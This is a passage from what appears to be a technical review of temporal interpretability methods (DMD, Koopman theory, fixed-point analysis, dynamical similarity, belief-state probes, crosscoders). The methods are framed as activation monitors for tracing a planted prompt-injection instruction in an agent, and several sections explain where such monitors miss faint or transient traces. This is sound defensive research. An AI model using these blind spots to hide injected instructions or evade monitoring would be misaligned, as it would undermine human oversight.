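Researchers often use the amplitudes to rank the modes by importance. Because the first snapshot may be unusual, Wu and colleagues also describe a version that fits the amplitudes to all the snapshots.

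### Half-lives and periods

An eigenvalue can be a complex number, $\lambda=\rho e^{i\theta}$, with size $\rho$ and angle $\theta$. Each step multiplies the mode's strength by $\rho$ and turns it through $\theta$. If $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, the mode fades, and

$$\text{half-life}=\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln\rho},\qquad \text{period}=\frac{2\pi}{|\theta|},$$

both measured in steps. If $\rho$ is above 1, the mode grows, and $\ln 2/\ln\rho$ is the time it takes to double. When the data are real numbers, complex eigenvalues come in pairs with opposite angles, and the two modes of a pair add up to a real oscillation.

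| Eigenvalue | What happens to the mode |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Halves at every step |
| 0.99 | Fades with a half-life of 69 steps |
| 1 | Stays constant |
| −0.9 | Changes sign at every step, with a half-life of 6.6 steps |
| ±0.9i | Repeats every 4 steps, with a half-life of 6.6 steps |
| ±1.11i | Repeats every 4 steps and doubles every 6.6 |

PCA produces nothing equivalent to these rates. *Data-driven model order reduction for structures with piecewise linear nonlinearity* (2026), a paper on mechanical vibrations, lists them among DMD's advantages.

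Small differences between eigenvalues matter for a monitor with a long memory. For a trace of the planted hotel instruction to keep half its strength over 3,000 tokens, its eigenvalue must be about 0.9998. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, less than a trillionth of the trace would remain.

The spacing of the snapshots limits which periods DMD can identify. A pattern that turns by 270 degrees between snapshots produces the same data as one that turns by 90 degrees the other way. On the step axis, where one snapshot may summarise 2,000 tokens, DMD can't recover the true period of anything that oscillates within a step.

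### A spiral forwards and backwards

Take the four snapshots $(1,0)$, $(0,0.9)$, $(-0.81,0)$ and $(0,-0.729)$. Each is the previous one after a quarter turn and a 10 percent reduction in length. The matrices are

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-0.81\\0&0.9&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.81&0\\0.9&0&-0.729\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of $X$ are about 1.29 and 0.9, and the directions in $U$ are the two coordinate axes, so at rank 2 the reduced operator is $A$ itself:

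$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.9\\0.9&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2+0.81=0$, which gives $\lambda=\pm0.9i$. The size is 0.9, so the half-life is $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.9\approx6.6$ steps. The angle is 90 degrees, so the period is four steps. The modes are $(1,-i)$ and $(1,i)$, each with an amplitude of one half. After one step they add up to

$$\tfrac12(0.9i)(1,-i)+\tfrac12(-0.9i)(1,i)=(0,0.9),$$

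the second snapshot. The model's prediction for the fifth is $(0.6561,0)$.

If the same four points are put in reverse order, the best map becomes the inverse of $A$, with eigenvalues of about $\pm1.11i$. The period is still four steps, but the pattern doubles every 6.6 steps instead of halving.

PCA can't distinguish the two sequences, because the mean and covariance of the points are the same in either order. A sparse autoencoder fitted to the points can't either, since its loss is a sum over individual points. It would give each point the same code in both sequences, so telling whether the pattern was fading or growing would require reading the codes in order.

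The points also illustrate the shuffled-order control. If we reorder them as $(1,0)$, $(-0.81,0)$, $(0,0.9)$, $(0,-0.729)$, the best linear map has eigenvalues of about −0.49 and −0.81. The four-step oscillation disappears, and the squared prediction error rises from zero to more than a third of the successors' total squared length.

For the control, researchers have to shuffle the snapshots before pairing them. As Tu and colleagues point out, $A$ depends only on which state follows which, so reordering the columns of $X$ and $Y$ together does not change it. For the same reason, researchers can pool pairs from many texts or runs, as long as no pair joins the end of one to the start of another.

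### The Koopman operator

A transformer is nonlinear, so fitting a linear map to its activations needs some justification. The usual one goes back to Bernard Koopman, who in 1931 proposed studying functions of a state instead of the state itself. Suppose that a fixed rule $F$ takes each state to the next, $x_{t+1}=F(x_t)$. An observable is a function $g$ that assigns a number to every state, such as one coordinate or a probe's score. The Koopman operator $\mathcal K$ converts an observable into its value one step later:

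$$(\mathcal Kg)(x)=g(F(x)).$$

This operator is linear even when $F$ isn't, because the next value of $g+h$ is always the next value of $g$ plus the next value of $h$. But it acts on a space of functions, which usually has infinitely many dimensions.

For example, let the state be a positive number $x$ that is squared at each step, so $F(x)=x^2$. The observable $\ln x$ doubles at every step, because $\ln x^2=2\ln x$, so a linear model with the single eigenvalue 2 describes it exactly. No linear model does this for $x$ alone, because $x^2$ isn't a constant multiple of $x$. Adding $x^2$ as a second observable doesn't help, since its next value is $x^4$, and adding $x^4$ would then require $x^8$, and so on forever.

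*The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (Colbrook, 2023) explains that DMD approximates the Koopman operator using only weighted sums of the state's coordinates as observables. Extended DMD adds nonlinear functions, such as products of coordinates. Researchers call the list of functions a dictionary, but they usually choose its entries in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its directions. *Ergodic theory, Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Computation of Spectral Properties* (2016) shows that DMD converges to a finite-dimensional version of the Koopman operator for ergodic systems, in which one long trajectory samples all the typical behaviour in the right proportions.

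DMD can produce spurious eigenvalues even for well-understood systems. Colbrook applied extended DMD to the Duffing oscillator, a frictionless mass moving between two valleys. Most of the eigenvalues were spurious, and adding more functions didn't remove them. For the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of three variables, the Koopman operator's only eigenvalue is the trivial value 1, but DMD still produced a full list of eigenvalues.

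Residual DMD tests each eigenvalue $\lambda$ separately by computing the corresponding observable at every snapshot and measuring how far its next value is from $\lambda$ times its current value. But if there are fewer snapshot pairs than functions, this error can be zero for every eigenvalue just because the model fits its data exactly.

Language models also violate an assumption of Koopman theory. Chowdhury, Chen and Edelman (2026) note in *Using Composition Operators to Linearize LLM Semantic Transformations* that the theory requires a rule that maps a space to itself, and they use a more general operator to study the map from prompts to responses. On the layer axis, the rule changes at each step, and on the token axis, the previous activation isn't enough to determine the next. DMD can still summarise the transitions on either axis, but Koopman theory doesn't guarantee that the eigenvalues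 DMD finds describe the model.

### Delays, kernels and inputs

Delay embedding helps when the current state doesn't contain enough information to predict the next. Suppose we record only the first coordinate of the spiral and get 1, 0, −0.81, 0, 0.6561. The first zero is followed by −0.81 and the second by 0.6561, so no function of the current reading can predict the next one. Least squares gives an eigenvalue of 0. But stacking each reading with its successor gives the states $(1,0)$, $(0,-0.81)$, $(-0.81,0)$ and $(0,0.6561)$, and DMD on these recovers $\pm0.9i$, because the extra reading supplies the information that was in the missing coordinate.

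Colbrook used delay embedding to recover the leading eigenvalues of the flow behind a cylinder from the velocity at a single point. The full simulation recorded the velocity at 160,000 points.

Higher-order DMD applies the same idea to whole vectors, and Joshi and colleagues used it on sequences of token activations. It suits the token axis because earlier positions directly influence the next activation. But stacking ten activations of 4,096 numbers each gives states of 40,960 numbers, and a 500-token text yields only 491 such states, so researchers usually compress the activations first.

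Kernel DMD is a way to use a very large set of nonlinear observables without computing them. A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a measure of similarity between two states that equals the dot product of their observables. For example, $(1+x\cdot x')^2$ covers all products of up to two coordinates, which for activations of 4,096 numbers means about 8.4 million functions. With $G_{ij}=k(x_i,x_j)$ and $C_{ij}=k(x_i,y_j)$, where $y_j$ is the successor of $x_j$, the method finds the eigenvalues of

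$$(G+\varepsilon I)^{-1}C.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the inversion stable. The matrices have one row per snapshot pair, so their size doesn't depend on the number of functions.

Kernel DMD is more flexible than linear DMD, but it doesn't always predict better. In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) compared the two on the layer-to-layer changes in Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba. The relative error was 0.190 for linear DMD, 0.245 for an identity baseline that assumes no change, and 0.64 for the best kernel. They tested only Gaussian kernels, which treat states as similar when they are close together. When the data weren't rescaled, the error fell with each narrower kernel they tried, so an even narrower one might have done better.

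The third variant, DMD with inputs, separates a system's own behaviour from outside influences:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is a known input, such as a summary of the text a tool has just returned. We fit both matrices together by stacking the inputs under the states and using least squares as before.

One example is a system that halves its state at every step and then adds the input. Starting at 1 with inputs 0, 1 and 1, it goes through 1, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.625. Ordinary DMD gives an eigenvalue of about 1.12, which would mean steady growth. DMD with inputs gives the correct values, $A=0.5$ and $B=1$. Colbrook found the same kind of error in a simulated system of 16,384 numbers, where ordinary DMD produced unstable modes that the system didn't have.

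The separation fails if the inputs depend too closely on the state. If $u_t$ always equals $0.2x_t$, only the sum $A+0.2B$ affects the data, and infinitely many pairs of $A$ and $B$ fit equally well. An agent's own tokens depend on its activations, so they are harder to treat as inputs than the text of a web page.

### Noise and mild nonlinearity

Dawson, Hemati and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing and correcting for the effect of sensor noise*, showed that measurement noise makes patterns appear to fade faster than they do. In one dimension, if the true state has a mean square of $S$ and independent noise adds $N$, the estimate approaches

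$$\lambda\,\frac{S}{S+N}.$$

Suppose a pattern never fades, so $\lambda=1$, and $S$ is 99 times $N$. DMD gives an eigenvalue of 0.99, which corresponds to a half-life of 69 steps. More data doesn't remove the error, because every snapshot is noisy. In simulations of an undamped oscillator, the error of ordinary DMD levelled off as the number of snapshots grew.

One remedy is to fit the data both forward and backward in time. In this example, the backward fit also gives 0.99, which implies a forward eigenvalue of $1/0.99\approx1.01$. The geometric mean of the two forward estimates is 1, the correct value.

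A computer can record activations without measurement error, but rapidly changing content could affect DMD in much the same way as measurement error. If a persistent trace of an instruction shares a direction with information that changes at every token, DMD may underestimate how long the trace lasts. Random disturbances that enter the state and carry over to later steps distort the estimate less. Tu and colleagues simulated a system with large disturbances of this kind, and DMD estimated an eigenvalue of 0.55 when the true value was 0.5.

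Noise causes more trouble for DMD when combined with nonlinearity. Wu and colleagues simulated a three-dimensional linear system and distorted the readings slightly by adding squares and products of the coordinates. The distorted paths looked almost the same as the originals, but once the simulation included noise, DMD and several noise-resistant variants often failed to recover the eigenvalues and made poor predictions. Colbrook writes that on noisy data DMD often can't reproduce even the series it was fitted to, and that it has been useful mainly as a diagnostic tool.

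### Exact fits and the choice of rank

The three snapshots $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ give two transitions. A linear map that moves the first coordinate into the second, moves the second into the third, and drops the third fits both transitions exactly. It predicts $(0,0,0)$ for the fourth snapshot, whatever the actual value is. A linear map can also fit the same three snapshots exactly in any other order.

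Tu and colleagues proved the general result that if the snapshots in $X$ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, some linear map takes each one exactly to its successor, even if the process that produced them was nonlinear. We should therefore expect an exact fit for a run of 40 actions. Such a fit is not evidence of linear dynamics, and comparing its training error with that of a shuffled-order control will show no difference.

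Only prediction on held-out data is informative in this situation. For the cylinder flow, Colbrook fitted the model to 120 snapshots and tested it on the next 880, where the error grew only slowly. For a language model, the test data should come from different texts or runs, because neighbouring activations share much of their context. The predictions should also beat the identity baseline.

Pooling also reduces the risk of an exact fit. Kayal and Dashti pooled 100 prompts per topic, which gave 3,600 transitions between states of 2,048 numbers. They kept 100 directions.

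Keeping fewer directions makes overfitting less likely, but the result can depend heavily on how many are kept. At rank 2, the eigenvalues for the spiral are $\pm0.9i$. At rank 1, only the first coordinate remains and the reduced operator is the number 0, so the model predicts that the state will be zero after one step.

*Another look at Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2024) explains that researchers usually choose the rank by looking for a sharp drop in the singular values. But singular values measure how much of the data lies in a direction, not how long a pattern lasts, so a faint, persistent trace of a planted instruction could fall outside the leading directions. A sparse autoencoder can similarly drop a small feature to stay within its sparsity limit. Dawson and colleagues note that without truncation, DMD usually returns as many modes as there are snapshot pairs, and many of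 them may be mostly noise. An eigenvalue that stays about the same over a range of ranks is therefore more credible than one that appears at a single rank.

### Temporary growth in a stable system

If every eigenvalue has a size below 1, every state eventually fades, but it may grow first. For example,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&2\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8. Starting from $(0,1)$, the first step gives $(2,0.8)$, which is already more than twice as long. After six steps the state is about $(5.39,0.26)$, and only then does it begin to shrink.

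This happens because the modes, $(1,0)$ and $(-20,1)$, point in almost opposite directions. The starting state is 20 times the first mode plus the second, so two large contributions nearly cancel. The second mode fades faster, so the cancellation weakens and the state grows. A large amplitude therefore doesn't always mean a large visible effect.

Tu and colleagues observed temporary growth in a simulated flow restricted to its stable part. A monitor that flagged only eigenvalues above 1 would miss this kind of growth. The largest singular value of $A$ is a useful addition because it is the greatest factor by which one step can lengthen any state. In this example it is about 2.3.

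### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

| | Sparse autoencoder | DMD |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns | A large dictionary of directions, of which each activation uses a few | One linear map, with its modes and eigenvalues |
| Typical data | Hundreds of millions of activations or more, from varied texts | Dozens of snapshots from one sequence, or thousands of pooled pairs |
| What a person can read off | Which concepts may be present in an activation | How fast each pattern fades, grows or repeats |

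A sparse autoencoder needs more data than DMD because it has to learn more values. An autoencoder with 65,536 features for activations of 4,096 numbers has more than 500 million weights. At rank 100, the reduced operator in DMD has 10,000 entries. DMD can therefore run on a single text, although the result may apply only to that text. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder once and use the same features on every text afterwards.

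Modes are harder to name than features because a mode typically has a nonzero entry for every coordinate and contributes something to every snapshot. An eigenvalue of 0.99 means that a pattern fades slowly, but it doesn't show whether the pattern concerns hotel prices or a planted instruction. To find out, researchers need other evidence, such as which tokens align most strongly with the mode or whether the mode resembles a trained probe's direction.

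DMD is also poorly suited to isolated events, because it fits the same map to the whole sequence. One solution is to fit a separate map to each of several shorter windows. Colbrook describes an analysis of sea surface temperatures from 1990 to 2010 that repeatedly halved the record and extracted the slow patterns from each part. The El Niño of 1997 appeared clearly in one of the short windows and was absent from a window in 1999. Another solution is to use switching models, which choose between several linear maps.

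Short windows contain few snapshots. A planted sentence of thirty tokens, for example, gives only 29 transitions, so DMD without truncation would probably fit them exactly whether or not the sentence contained an instruction.

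## Tests on networks whose dynamics are known

DMD returns eigenvalues for any sequence, and a sparse autoencoder returns features for any set of activations, so getting a result is not evidence that it is right. A good way to check a method is to test it on a network whose workings the researcher already knows, either from its update rule or from the process that generated its training data. Most of these tests use recurrent networks or very small transformers.

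### Fixed points of recurrent networks

Recurrent networks were a standard design for processing text before transformers replaced them. They read one token $x_t$ at a time and use it to update a single state vector, $h_{t+1}=F(h_t,x_t)$. The rule $F$ is the same at every step, and the current state and token determine the next state. In a transformer, neither the sequence of layers nor the sequence of token positions has both properties. Because researchers know $F$, they can calculate a linear approximation of it directly, whereas DMD estimates one from data.

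David Sussillo and Omri Barak proposed a way to do this for trained networks in 2013. A fixed point $h^*$ is a state that the network leaves unchanged when the input is zero. To find fixed points, one starts from states that the network visits and adjusts them to make $\|h-F(h,0)\|^2$ as small as possible. Near a fixed point, the network is approximately linear:

$$h_{t+1}-h^*\approx J(h_t-h^*)+Kx_t.$$

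The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each coordinate of the next state changes with each coordinate of the current state. $K$ contains the corresponding rates for the input. The eigenvalues of $J$ have the same meaning as in DMD, but only near $h^*$.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied this method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 approximate fixed points, arranged along a curve. Researchers call this a line attractor because the state quickly returns to the line when pushed off it but doesn't drift along it. Words like "great" pushed the state towards one end and words like "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. The state's position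 on the line was therefore a running count of positive and negative words.

The slowest mode had an eigenvalue of 0.999, which corresponds to a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, the time a disturbance takes to fall to 37 percent of its original size. Yelp reviews average about 175 words, so by the end of an average review the first word's effect would still have about 84 percent of its original strength.

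PCA, a static method, also found part of this structure. The first two or three principal components accounted for about 90 percent of the variance in the network's states, and the line was visible in them. But the researchers needed the eigenvalues, not just PCA, to explain why the state stayed in place during neutral words.

The linear approximation had an error of about 10 percent after one step, and the errors accumulated. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues used it to process whole reviews, it classified them much worse than the original network. An approximation can therefore identify the right mechanism without matching the network's performance. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 percent worse than the network, so the task itself didn't require much nonlinearity.

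Counting words can't explain how a network handles "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied this with an artificial task in which "extremely" affected the next word and "not" affected the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor, along with faster-fading modes for the two modifiers. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) also uses fixed-point analysis and describes how the line generalises to tasks with more categories. With three categories the attractors form a triangle, and with $N$ they form the equivalent shape in $N-1$ dimensions.

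### Switching between linear approximations

A network with many fixed points has many linear approximations, and it isn't always clear which one to use. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, trained a second network, $E$, to choose. At each step it takes the current state $a_{t-1}$ of the linear model and selects a point $e_t=E(a_{t-1})$ near which to approximate the recurrent network:

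$$a_t-e_t=J(e_t)(a_{t-1}-e_t)+K(e_t)u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the input. An ordinary switching linear dynamical system has a fixed number of regimes, each with its own linear map. Here the maps come from the recurrent network's own weights, and there can be a continuous range of them.

Smith and colleagues trained the recurrent network and the switching model together. The loss penalised each model's errors on the task, differences between the two models' states, and any movement of the chosen points under the network's update rule.

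One test was a memory task with three input channels, in which the network had to output the last nonzero signal from each. Eight combinations were possible, and the trained network had eight fixed points. The switching model could follow the network through an entire trial, whereas the older method drifted away unless it was given the network's true state at every step.

However, joint training changed the network. Its fixed points were arranged differently from those of an ordinary network trained on the memory task. When Smith and colleagues started joint training from the ordinary network's weights, the fixed points changed to the jointly trained arrangement. Some of the improvement therefore came from making the network easier to approximate. In a second task, which required adding up one of two noisy signals and ignoring the other, joint training made little difference to the fixed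 points.

Applying this kind of joint training to a finished language model would mean retraining the model one wanted to explain. Later work instead fits switching models to recorded activations, which leaves the language model unchanged but requires estimating the linear maps from data.

### Comparing the dynamics of two networks

Two networks can solve a task in the same way even if their states look different. In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to detect this. It fits a linear map to each network's states by DMD with delay embedding, then looks for the rotation or reflection $C$ that brings the two maps closest together:

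$$d(A_1,A_2)=\min_{C}\|A_1-CA_2C^{-1}\|_F.$$

For example, a comparison of geometry can't distinguish the forward and reversed versions of the spiral from the previous section, but the distance between their fitted maps is 0.30. Ostrow and colleagues also use a version of this distance that measures the angle between the matrices. Applied directly to these two maps, it gives zero, because once a reflection has aligned them they differ only in overall size, which doesn't affect the angle.

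Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 recurrent networks of several designs, trained on the three-channel memory task. A standard geometric comparison grouped the networks by design. DSA gave distances close to zero between them, which is correct, since earlier work had found that they all use eight stable states arranged like the corners of a cube.

They tested the opposite case with three systems for making decisions from noisy evidence. One moved towards either of two stable states, one had a line attractor, and one gradually lost the evidence. They chose the inputs so that the average path was the same in all three. The geometric comparison couldn't distinguish the systems, while a classifier using DSA distances was almost perfectly accurate. But the geometric method received only the average paths, while DSA received 200 noisy runs per network. The test shows that the runs contained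 information about the dynamics, but a static method might have found some of it given the individual runs.

DSA's results depend on technical choices. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) points out, for example, that the number of delays needs tuning. In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) raise the more basic objection that DSA can make equivalent systems look different and different systems look equivalent. They consider two systems equivalent if relabelling the states of one produces the other, but DSA allows only rotations and reflections, which are often not the right relabelling.

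The matrix from the previous section that produced temporary growth illustrates the problem:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&2\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

These are the same system in different coordinates, but the DSA distance between them is 1.95. Allowing any invertible matrix $C$, an option that Ostrow and colleagues mention, would reduce the distance to zero. Whether that is better depends on the purpose, because only $A_1$ allows temporary growth, which could matter for monitoring.

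Godara and colleagues also took a simple system that moves steadily towards a midpoint and relabelled its states in increasingly complicated ways. The DSA distance from the original rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8, even though the system itself never changed. The distance under their own method never exceeded about 0.08. But they had told their method which family of relabellings to search, which nobody would know for two language models.

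### Separating a network's dynamics from its inputs

DSA can also report a difference in dynamics when only the inputs differ. In *InputDSA*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) addressed this by fitting the two matrices of DMD with inputs, $A$ and $B$, and comparing each between systems. They simulated four systems by pairing each of two choices of $A$ with each of two choices of $B$, so they knew which systems shared a matrix. Each system had 20 coordinates, but the methods were given only two.

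The silhouette score measures how clearly groups are separated and has a maximum of 1. In one example, grouping systems by their own dynamics scored 0.60 with DMD, 0.68 with DMD with inputs, and 0.94 with subspace identification, which estimates the unobserved part of the state from past readings and inputs before fitting the matrices. Grouping by the effect of inputs scored 0.19 with DMD with inputs and 0.83 with subspace identification. DMD with inputs scored lower because an input can affect an unobserved coordinate first and reach the observed ones several steps later, and the method counts this delayed effect as part of the system's own dynamics.

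Huang and colleagues then compared recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning and found that dynamics were similar among the successful networks and varied more among the unsuccessful ones. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies the same comparison to recurrent networks in reinforcement learning. It treats the previous action as part of the input, although the action depends on the network's state, just as a language-model agent's own tokens depend on the model's state.

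### Belief states in small transformers

For transformers, researchers can control the process that generates the training data, such as a hidden Markov model. This process has a few hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state. Someone who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the hidden state, but can calculate the probability of each possible state. These probabilities form a belief state, which contains all the information from past tokens that helps predict future ones.

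If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the correct belief after token $x$ is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}.$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of moving from one hidden state to another while emitting $x$. The denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator, so the new probabilities sum to one. The update for each token is a linear map specific to that token, followed by normalisation.

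In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. They used linear regression to predict the correct belief about the hidden state from the transformer's activations. The possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the regression recovered this fractal from the final layer's activations. The regression also worked on held-out data when fitted to only 20 percent of the activations. When the researchers randomly reassigned the beliefs to different activations, the fractal disappeared.

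A static method succeeded here. The regression, a linear probe that predicts probabilities instead of a yes-or-no label, recovered the result of a long sequence of updates from one activation. A second process, which emits two random bits followed by a third that depends on both, shows a limitation. It has 36 distinct belief states, and no single layer of the transformer represented all of them well. The activations of all layers together did, so a probe on one layer would have missed information held in the others.

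### A two-state example

Suppose there are two hidden states, A and B. At each step, state A emits the token "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" with probability 0.2, and state B does the reverse. The process then stays in the same state with probability 0.9. The two matrices are

$$T^{(a)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.08\\0.02&0.18\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(b)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.18&0.02\\0.08&0.72\end{pmatrix}.$$

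Starting from $\eta=(0.5,0.5)$, the token "a" gives $\eta T^{(a)}=(0.37,0.13)$, which normalises to $(0.74,0.26)$. The token "b" gives $(0.26,0.74)$.

DMD would fit one linear map to the belief sequences. With enough data, least squares finds the average next belief, weighted by the probability of each token. That probability is the same quantity as the denominator in the update, so the two cancel:

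$$\sum_x \big(\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf 1\big)\frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}=\eta\big(T^{(a)}+T^{(b)}\big)=\eta\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

This averaged operator has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.8. The eigenvalue of 0.8 is meaningful because it gives the rate at which old evidence about the hidden state loses value. But the operator leaves $(0.5,0.5)$ unchanged whatever the next token is. From $(0.74,0.26)$, it predicts a probability of 0.692 for state A, but the correct value is 0.835 after "a" and 0.433 after "b". Its expected squared error is 0.037, only slightly below the identity baseline's 0.040.

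A model with inputs can add a fixed amount that depends on the token. In this example, it could multiply the belief's distance from 0.5 by 0.8 at each step, then add 0.24 for "a" or subtract 0.24 for "b". The table compares the probability of state A under each method, starting from 0.5.

| Tokens | Correct update | Averaged operator | Fixed operator plus token push |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.740 | 0.500 | 0.740 |
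| a, a | 0.835 | 0.500 | 0.932 |
| a, a, a | 0.862 | 0.500 | 1.086 |
| a, a, b | 0.547 | 0.500 | 0.606 |

The model with a push moves in the right direction, but it can produce a probability above 1. Smaller numbers would prevent this, but the model would still not be exact, because the correct effect of a token depends on the current belief. The first "a" adds 0.240 and the second only 0.095. A model that selects $T^{(a)}$ or $T^{(b)}$ according to the token and then normalises gives the first column exactly. This is a switching linear model whose regime is visible because the token determines it.

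### How attention approximates the update

The correct update has to happen one token at a time, but a transformer's attention heads process all earlier tokens in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that attention in small one-layer transformers adds up a separate contribution from each earlier token, and that these contributions shrink with distance at a rate set by an eigenvalue of the averaged operator. For one version of the three-state process, the eigenvalue was 0.55, so a token's contribution halved about every 1.2 tokens.

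In the two-state example, this sum is exactly the fixed operator plus a token push. The feed-forward network then nonlinearly transforms the sum into approximately the correct belief. A linear model with inputs would therefore describe the activations well after attention but less well after the feed-forward network, even though both are at the same token and layer.

The theory also predicted that a transformer with one attention head would fail on some versions of the process. In these versions the eigenvalue is negative, so a token's contribution should change sign with every step, but attention weights can't be negative. As predicted, the one-head transformer learned only an incomplete version of the beliefs. A transformer with two heads learned the correct pattern, with one head supplying the positive contributions and the other the negative ones. This is stronger evidence than a successful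 probe because it connects the eigenvalue to how the model computes its beliefs.

### The gap between small networks and language models

In small networks, linear methods can recover real mechanisms, and a probe can decode the result of a long computation. Large language models differ in ways that affect both findings. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas a language model uses tens of thousands of tokens. They expect the belief state for natural language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could store it only in compressed form. Nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for ordinary text, so the labels needed to train a probe are unavailable. Piotrowski and colleagues studied attention that depended mostly on the distance between tokens, while a language model's attention may depend heavily on the tokens'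 content.

The temporal methods are also harder to check on language models than on networks whose dynamics are known. Along the token axis, each activation shows only part of the model's state, like the two observed coordinates in the simulations by Huang and colleagues. The "input" is also harder to define. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) used subspace identification to compare recordings from animal brains with five language models. It found that inputs explained more of the change in the language models than previous states did, but this result depended on the number of dimensions used to represent the input.

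A simulation in the same preprint shows a risk of fitting eigenvalues across layers. It used a chain in which each stage passes its signal only to the next. The chain's true eigenvalues are all zero, because any signal eventually leaves the last stage, but the fitted value was about 0.5. Tiny errors are enough to cause this, since an error of one part in a thousand can move the eigenvalues of a ten-stage chain from 0 to about 0.5. A transformer's layers differ from such a chain because of the residual stream, but they also form a fixed sequence with no loops. An eigenvalue fitted across layers may therefore suggest persistent dynamics that the model doesn't have.

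## Following computation from layer to layer

Sparse dictionaries normally describe one layer at a time. To explain how a model gets from its input to its next token, researchers can link features in different layers and test which ones causally affect others. Alternatively, they can treat the layers as time steps and fit a model of how the hidden state changes from one layer to the next.

### One code for several layers

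If a feature for "instruction addressed to the assistant" is present from layer 10 to layer 20, eleven separate SAEs will learn it eleven times, with nothing to show that the copies belong together. Anthropic researchers introduced crosscoders in 2024 to avoid this. A crosscoder converts the activations of several layers at one token position into a single code and reconstructs every layer from it:

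$$z=S\Big(\sum_\ell W_\ell h_\ell+c\Big),\qquad \hat h_\ell=b_\ell+\sum_i z_i\phi_{i,\ell}.$$

Each feature has one strength $z_i$ but a separate direction $\phi_{i,\ell}$ at every layer, so the model can represent the same concept differently as depth increases. Training minimises the reconstruction error averaged over layers.

In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested whether crosscoder features span several layers. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of each of four small models. Judging by the lengths of the directions $\phi_{i,\ell}$, the features seemed spread almost evenly over all eight. They then set one layer's activation to zero at a time and measured how much each feature's strength changed. Dividing the sum of the eight relative changes by the largest gives an effective number of layers. For example, if removing one layer changes a feature's strength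 by 90 percent and removing any other changes it by 10 percent, the result is (0.9 + 0.7)/0.9, or about 1.8. The average over real features was about 2.

The concepts themselves may still have been present in more than two layers. The residual stream carries most of its content forward, so a crosscoder can often detect a concept at one layer and use that to reconstruct the activations at other layers. The score measures where the crosscoder detects a concept, which may be only some of the layers where the model stores it.

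Demou and colleagues built each feature's directions from components shared across layers, and they hid random layers during training so that features relying on a single layer would sometimes fail. Together, these changes roughly doubled the effective number of layers each feature depended on. However, classification was best with shared components and no hiding, with average F1 scores of 74 to 82 out of 100 across the four models, compared with 68 to 74 with hiding and about 65 for ordinary SAEs. Sharing components didn't raise the effective number of layers without hiding, so the better classification can't be due to features that depend on more layers.

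### Matching features by direction

Researchers can also link existing dictionaries. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) does this for Gemma 2 2B, mostly with public SAEs. The method takes a feature's direction after a layer and finds the most similar direction in each of three other dictionaries, one trained on the residual stream before that layer, one on the output of the layer's attention heads and one on the output of its feed-forward network.

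If only the earlier residual stream has a close match, the layer probably just passed the feature on. If only the attention or feed-forward output has one, the layer probably created the feature. Close matches in both suggest that the layer modified an existing feature. If there are no close matches, the method can't be used to tell where the feature came from. Repeating the comparison layer by layer produces a flow graph of the feature's history. The comparison uses only the dictionaries' weights, so it doesn't require running the model on any text.

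To test whether the matches were causal, Laptev and colleagues removed a feature's match from the activation and checked whether the feature switched off. This worked much more often with the closest match than with a random choice from the five closest. On real texts, many features in the first six layers had no active match. From about layer 16 onwards, a growing share of features continued from the layer before.

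A flow graph contains no token positions, though. For the hotel agent, it might show that attention introduced a feature for the outside address, but not which earlier token the address came from. The graph also describes typical connections, which may be irrelevant to a particular prompt.

### How an attribution graph works

Attribution graphs trace the causes of one token on one prompt. They use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward network's output from its input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version in which each feature can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of its own layer and all later ones:

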